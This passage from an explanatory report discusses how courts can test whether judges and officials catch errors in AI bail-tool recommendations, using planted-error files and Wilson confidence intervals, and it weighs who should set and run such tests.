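The method needs many cases. With about 1,900 cases, the Dane County researchers could estimate the effect on agreement to within about four percentage points. A county with 300 hearings a year would have a margin of error of about ten points, so an effect of 5.6 points, as in Dane County, would be hard to distinguish from chance. Small counties could pool their cases, but only if they used the same tool in similar hearings.

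Hiding the output also doesn't show which individual decisions the tool changed. Judges will notice when the printout is missing and may take more care with those cases, which would distort the comparison. Some defendants will also miss whatever benefit the tool brings. That seems ethically acceptable while nobody knows whether the tool helps, but the court should end the test once the answer is clear.

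### Planting wrong recommendations

The most direct way to test whether reviewers notice mistakes is to plant errors in case files. The tester takes closed cases, changes the names, and gives some of them recommendations that are definitely wrong. For example, the clerk might have counted the same missed court date twice, or the printout might belong to a different defendant. Officials decide the cases as usual, and the tester counts how many errors they catch.

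The number of planted errors matters as much as the share caught. Suppose the authority requires reviewers to catch more than half. If they catch 30 of 50, or 60%, they seem to pass, but they may have been lucky. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a share *p* caught out of *n* planted errors, a standard formula called the Wilson interval is

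(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 50, the interval is 0.593 ± 0.131, or about 46% to 72%. The reviewers' true rate could be below half, so the test has not shown they meet the standard. If the result were 120 of 200, the share would be the same, but the interval would be about 53% to 67%, so the reviewers would pass.

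The last column below shows how often a group whose true rate is 60% would pass a test of each size.

| Errors caught | 95% interval | Shows a rate above half? | Chance of passing if the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% | No | 13% |
| 30 of 50 | 46% to 72% | No | 34% |
| 60 of 100 | 50.2% to 69% | Only just | 54% |
| 120 of 200 | 53% to 67% | Yes | 83% |

A test with 50 planted errors would therefore fail good reviewers about two times in three. An agency that wanted to keep weak reviewers could misuse this uncertainty by running a small test and announcing that it found no evidence of a problem. The rule should put the burden of proof on the agency, so that an unclear result does not count as a pass.

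The calculation assumes that every result is independent. If ten judges decide 20 planted cases each and two of them miss nearly all of theirs, the combined figure of 120 catches out of 200 would not show this, and the interval would understate the uncertainty about how other judges would do. Twenty cases are also too few to estimate any one judge's catch rate precisely, as the first row shows.

The tester must also include sound recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. As the comparison of Reviewers A and B showed, the errors that reviewers catch may not outweigh the sound recommendations they wrongly overturn. Whether they do depends on how often the real tool is wrong, so the authority also needs a good estimate of the tool's error rate.

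A tester could require a high catch rate for errors that could lead to the wrong official response and tolerate more misses among trivial ones. Recidiviz, which develops software for corrections agencies, separates these serious errors from those that only cause hassle, such as a wrong time in a transcript. Its *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* gives the example of a serious error in which a note states that a client uses drugs when the client said the opposite.

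A planted-error test covers only clear-cut mistakes, such as a double-counted court date. An auditor cannot plant a recommendation that everyone would agree is "too harsh". Langer and colleagues make the same point about fairness, which has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Reviewers who pass the test may still miss faults that no single file reveals, like those in the Dutch probation formula.

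### Keeping the test away from real defendants

A tester should never plant errors in live cases. If the judge missed one, the court would jail someone, or release someone dangerous, because of an experiment. Even if the tester planned to step in before the order took effect, the lawyers would be arguing over a false document, and defendants would have good reason to distrust later printouts.

Training files avoid this, but they are less realistic. Judges know that nobody will go to jail, and they may read more carefully because someone is watching. The results therefore probably show reviewers at their best. If reviewers still miss half of the errors, the court has important evidence that their review is unreliable. A good score is weaker evidence that they would catch errors on a busy day.

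A paper file also leaves out the hearing. If a defendant missed court because he was in the hospital, the judge might learn of it only by asking his lawyer. A mock hearing in which the lawyer mentions the hospital only if asked would be a better test of whether the judge asks than a file that already includes the hospital records.

The time needed for testing is an obstacle. If half of the files contain errors, judges will soon become unusually suspicious. If the share is kept to one in five, a test with 200 errors needs 1,000 files. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 167 hours, or roughly a working day for each of 20 judges, not counting the time needed to write the files and analyze the results. A large city could run such a test every year or two, but a rural court with two judges could not.

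States could build one bank of files for all their courts and run the test at judicial training events. The Council on Criminal Justice leaves open whether states or professional bodies should provide shared services to smaller agencies, and a test bank would be a good candidate. The files would have to change regularly, because judges would soon tell each other which ones contain errors.

### Who chooses the passing level

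The share of errors that reviewers should catch, whether half or nine in ten, depends on how bad it is to jail someone needlessly compared with releasing someone who commits a crime, and on how much the public will spend to avoid either. No statistical method can settle that choice. Elected lawmakers, or a body that answers to them, should make it in public. The software company and the agency should both give evidence, but neither should set the level, because both have an interest in a standard they can already meet.

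An outside body should run the test. In October 2026 the Law Commission of Ontario recommended provincial legislation on AI in criminal justice, with risk categories, a public register of systems and a dedicated supervisory body. Until that body exists, the Commission would give extra oversight duties to existing institutions such as the Inspector General of Policing. A body like this could test police and prison staff without much difficulty.

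Judges are harder to test, because a government that grades them could put pressure on their rulings. A judicial council could run the test instead, publish results for the court as a whole, and give each judge their own result in private. This would protect judges' independence, but defendants would not know whether their judge was one of those who missed nearly everything.

Contracts may help in the meantime. Bauer expects that until late 2027, contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real in the EU, if anything does. A county buying a bail tool could sign a contract that requires the supplier to help build test files and lets the county cancel if reviewers fail the test. The defendant would not be a party to that contract and probably could not enforce it.

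US states that legislate a threshold also risk having federal policy override it. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* examines how Congress, states and other bodies could turn the task force's recommendations into lasting rules. It notes that a White House policy framework of March 2026 calls for federal policy that would override state AI laws.

The rule should also say what happens when reviewers fail the test. If they cannot catch enough of the errors made by a tool that sorts files, the agency can reasonably drop the review and check the software directly. If they fail with a detention tool, the court can retrain and retest them, but it should stop showing them the tool's output until they pass.
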